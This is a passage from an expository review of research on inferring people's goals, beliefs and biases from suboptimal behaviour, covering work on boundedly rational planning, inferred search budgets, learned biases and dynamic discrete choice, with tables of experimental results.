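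In the second experiment, participants didn't see the earlier walks and weren't told whether the walker knew which places were open. The participants, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other, wrote their own explanations. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested, for example, that the walker took the detour because she was heading for a noodle shop along it and didn't know it was closed. For each walk, the model had the same three leading explanations as the participants. It also gave temptation a lower score, because a tempted walker takes these routes only if her values fall within a narrow range, as the bounds on $V$ illustrate.

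In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, two ending with a doughnut and one with a café meal, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with the model's 59%. They give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, although for 50 separate answers it would be nearer 14. Either margin allows for an even split, but the result is still evidence against simply counting choices, which would have favoured the doughnuts.

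### Goals behind plans that fail

People also plan badly because they can't think through every possibility. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, study a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, where each key works only once. One simulated player wants the blue gem, which takes more than one key to reach. It uses its first key on the nearest door and can then no longer reach the gem. A player who looked far enough ahead would not have done this, so an observer who assumes good planning may take the failure as evidence that the player wanted something else.

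Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the player can consider only a limited number of situations when searching for a plan. The limit varies at random, with an average of 38 in their main tests. The search favours situations that seem close to the goal. When the player reaches the limit, it carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

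The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every action, the observer shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it. The observer extends a hypothetical plan only when the player's actions reach its end, so it doesn't have to work out complete plans for every goal in advance.

The table compares this method with two observers who assume logit choice. One of them could use the recorded routes in advance to decide which situations to study, which is impossible when watching someone live. Each cell shows how often the true goal ranked first after a quarter and three quarters of the actions.

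| Task | Limited search | Logit | Logit with routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

The ordinary logit observer did no better than chance in two tasks, largely because its calculations had not converged. With the routes known in advance, it was ahead in every task by the three-quarter point. So the main advantages of assuming limited search were speed and, in three tasks, an earlier correct guess. The test also favoured this method, because the method's own model of limited search generated the imperfect routes.

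The limited-search method's advantage is clearer when plans go wrong. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the player's goal as the player moved. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search method's and at 0.51 with those of the logit method that had the routes in advance. On one route, the player turned back for a second key, and people switched their guess to the gem that required it. The logit method still favoured the previous gem, because it assigns a fairly high probability to players undoing their own steps by mistake.

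Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on routes by five people. Given three quarters of the actions, it identified the goal in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% with the blocks. But it only had to choose from a short list of goals, whereas people in ordinary life could be pursuing almost anything.

### How far ahead someone looks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the distribution of the search budget beforehand, while Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer it from the decisions. They imagine someone who goes to an orange star in a maze where both it and a blue star are easy to reach, but to the blue star in a maze where the way to the orange one is hard to find. A limited search can explain the switch. Logit choice can't if the orange star is equally valuable and equally far away in both mazes, because the logit formula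 depends only on what an action is worth and not on how hard that is to work out.

The observer needs the planner's decisions in both mazes, because the decision in the hard maze alone could also come from a planner who prefers blue. Once the observer knows the preference from the easy maze, the decision in the hard one shows that the planner's search is limited.

Jacob and colleagues assume that a person draws a budget before each decision, from a distribution that describes that person or group. The observer looks for the rewards and distributions that make the decisions most probable, averaging over all possible budgets. This is practical for planning methods that improve step by step. A search of 20 steps produces the results of every shorter search along the way, so computing all 20 results takes no longer than computing the last one.

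In Jacob and colleagues' first test, five simulated players looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the players' next moves, compared with 20% for logit choice with an inferred precision. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to the inferred rewards. If so, the method inferred the players' limitations more accurately than their objectives, even though it assumed the right kind of search. But the players also chose partly at random, so some errors were unavoidable.

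The chess data come from games between people on the website Lichess. Jacob and colleagues first used about six million moves to train a network that suggests likely moves and estimates how good a position is. They then inferred search budgets from a separate set of about 75,000 moves by players in three bands of skill. The network alone predicted 42.06% of moves. Adding a search of fixed length raised this to 43.64%, and inferring a budget for each skill band raised it to 44.17%. A rival method, which infers how much players rely on their first impression of a position, reached 43.77%. Inferring budgets therefore beat the rival method by 0.4 points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves.

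The budgets are more persuasive because they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time to think, which the method didn't require. But the experiment doesn't test whether an observer can separate aims from limitations, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and fixed the values of positions before inferring the budgets.

A further test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener. The inferred budgets suggested that the least successful pairs took words literally, while players in better pairs partly reasoned about how their partner would understand the words. Overall, the method predicted no better than a logit model. It scored 84.0% to the logit model's 83.9% when the players were grouped by skill, and 82.7% to 83.5% when the rounds were grouped by difficulty, so different accounts of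 a person's limitations can predict almost equally well.

### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge the decision maker's objective. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

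Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias. This is impossible without some restriction on how the person might plan, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both on 12 simulated planners moving around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six were perfect, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and the others were the same six with random error added. A neural network learned to predict a planner's behaviour from a map and its rewards. The observer inferred unknown rewards by adjusting them until the network's output matched what the planner did.

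With known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 tasks, and the observer then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Without known rewards, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the observer then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together on 8,000 tasks. The score is the reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages below are split by whether the planners made random errors.

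| The observer's model of the planner | Without random error | With random error | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed perfect | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed logit | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned assuming near-optimality | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation, assumed nearly perfect | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

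Learning the planner raised the average by about 10 points over the logit assumption when some rewards were known, and by about 7 when none were. But for planners without random error, learning was hardly better than assuming a perfect planner, even though five of the six had a systematic bias. Much of the gain seems to come from detecting whether a planner makes random errors. The clearest exceptions are the naive and sophisticated planners with random error, for which learning from known rewards scored almost 99 and the logit assumption scored 77 or less.

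Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. The exact calculation, which ignores the planners' biases, did score about 9 points higher than learning for planners without random error, but it did far worse for those with random error. An observer can also score well by finding the most rewarding square, without knowing what the others are worth.

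Starting from a perfect planner was essential. When the observer instead adjusted the rewards and an untrained network together, the average score fell to 2.6, although this version predicted behaviour better. When observing the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of moves on maps with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Accurate predictions, even in new surroundings, therefore did not mean that the observer had found the objective.

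All the planners were simulated. Shah and colleagues also call it a very strong assumption that the bias is the same across tasks, because people may use different shortcuts in different areas of life.

### Preferences, beliefs and discounting

Economists have long studied how to separate these three parts of a decision. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews their work alongside the corresponding work in computer science. Most of the models it covers assume that people plan optimally with a constant discount factor. Under that assumption, a walker who changes her mind at the shop door would be responding to something the observer can't see, such as the smell of fresh doughnuts.

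Even if a person plans optimally, there are far more unknowns than their choices can determine. Suppose the person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each. An observer can learn ten choice probabilities, but must infer 20 rewards, 180 probabilities that describe what the person expects each action to lead to, and the discount factor.

Researchers usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They often take the discount factor as known too, although Rawat and Rust cite a proof that certain restrictions on the rewards are enough to identify it. The observer can then infer the rewards if the reward of one action is known in every situation. For instance, researchers studying readers of serialised fiction set the reward for giving up the story at zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit every choice perfectly,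 but its predictions for a new environment may be wrong.

The observer can also start from a known objective and infer beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game they are serving, so where they serve can show what they expect from each direction. Rawat and Rust report that a 2025 study of these players attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs. This inference works for the same reason as Shah and colleagues' use of tasks with known rewards.

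Observing the same person in different environments also helps. If actions have sufficiently different consequences in two environments, an observer who knows the person's beliefs and discount factor can identify the rewards up to a constant. Another result in the review shows that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. Some predictions about new policies are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an observer may be able to make them without knowing the true reward.

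Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't plan optimally, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs. An experiment could sometimes distinguish the two. For example, the observer could tell the walker that the nearer doughnut shop is open. If she wanted a doughnut but didn't know about that shop, she will now go there. If she is naive, she will set out for the café again and give in to temptation at the same doughnut shop as before.
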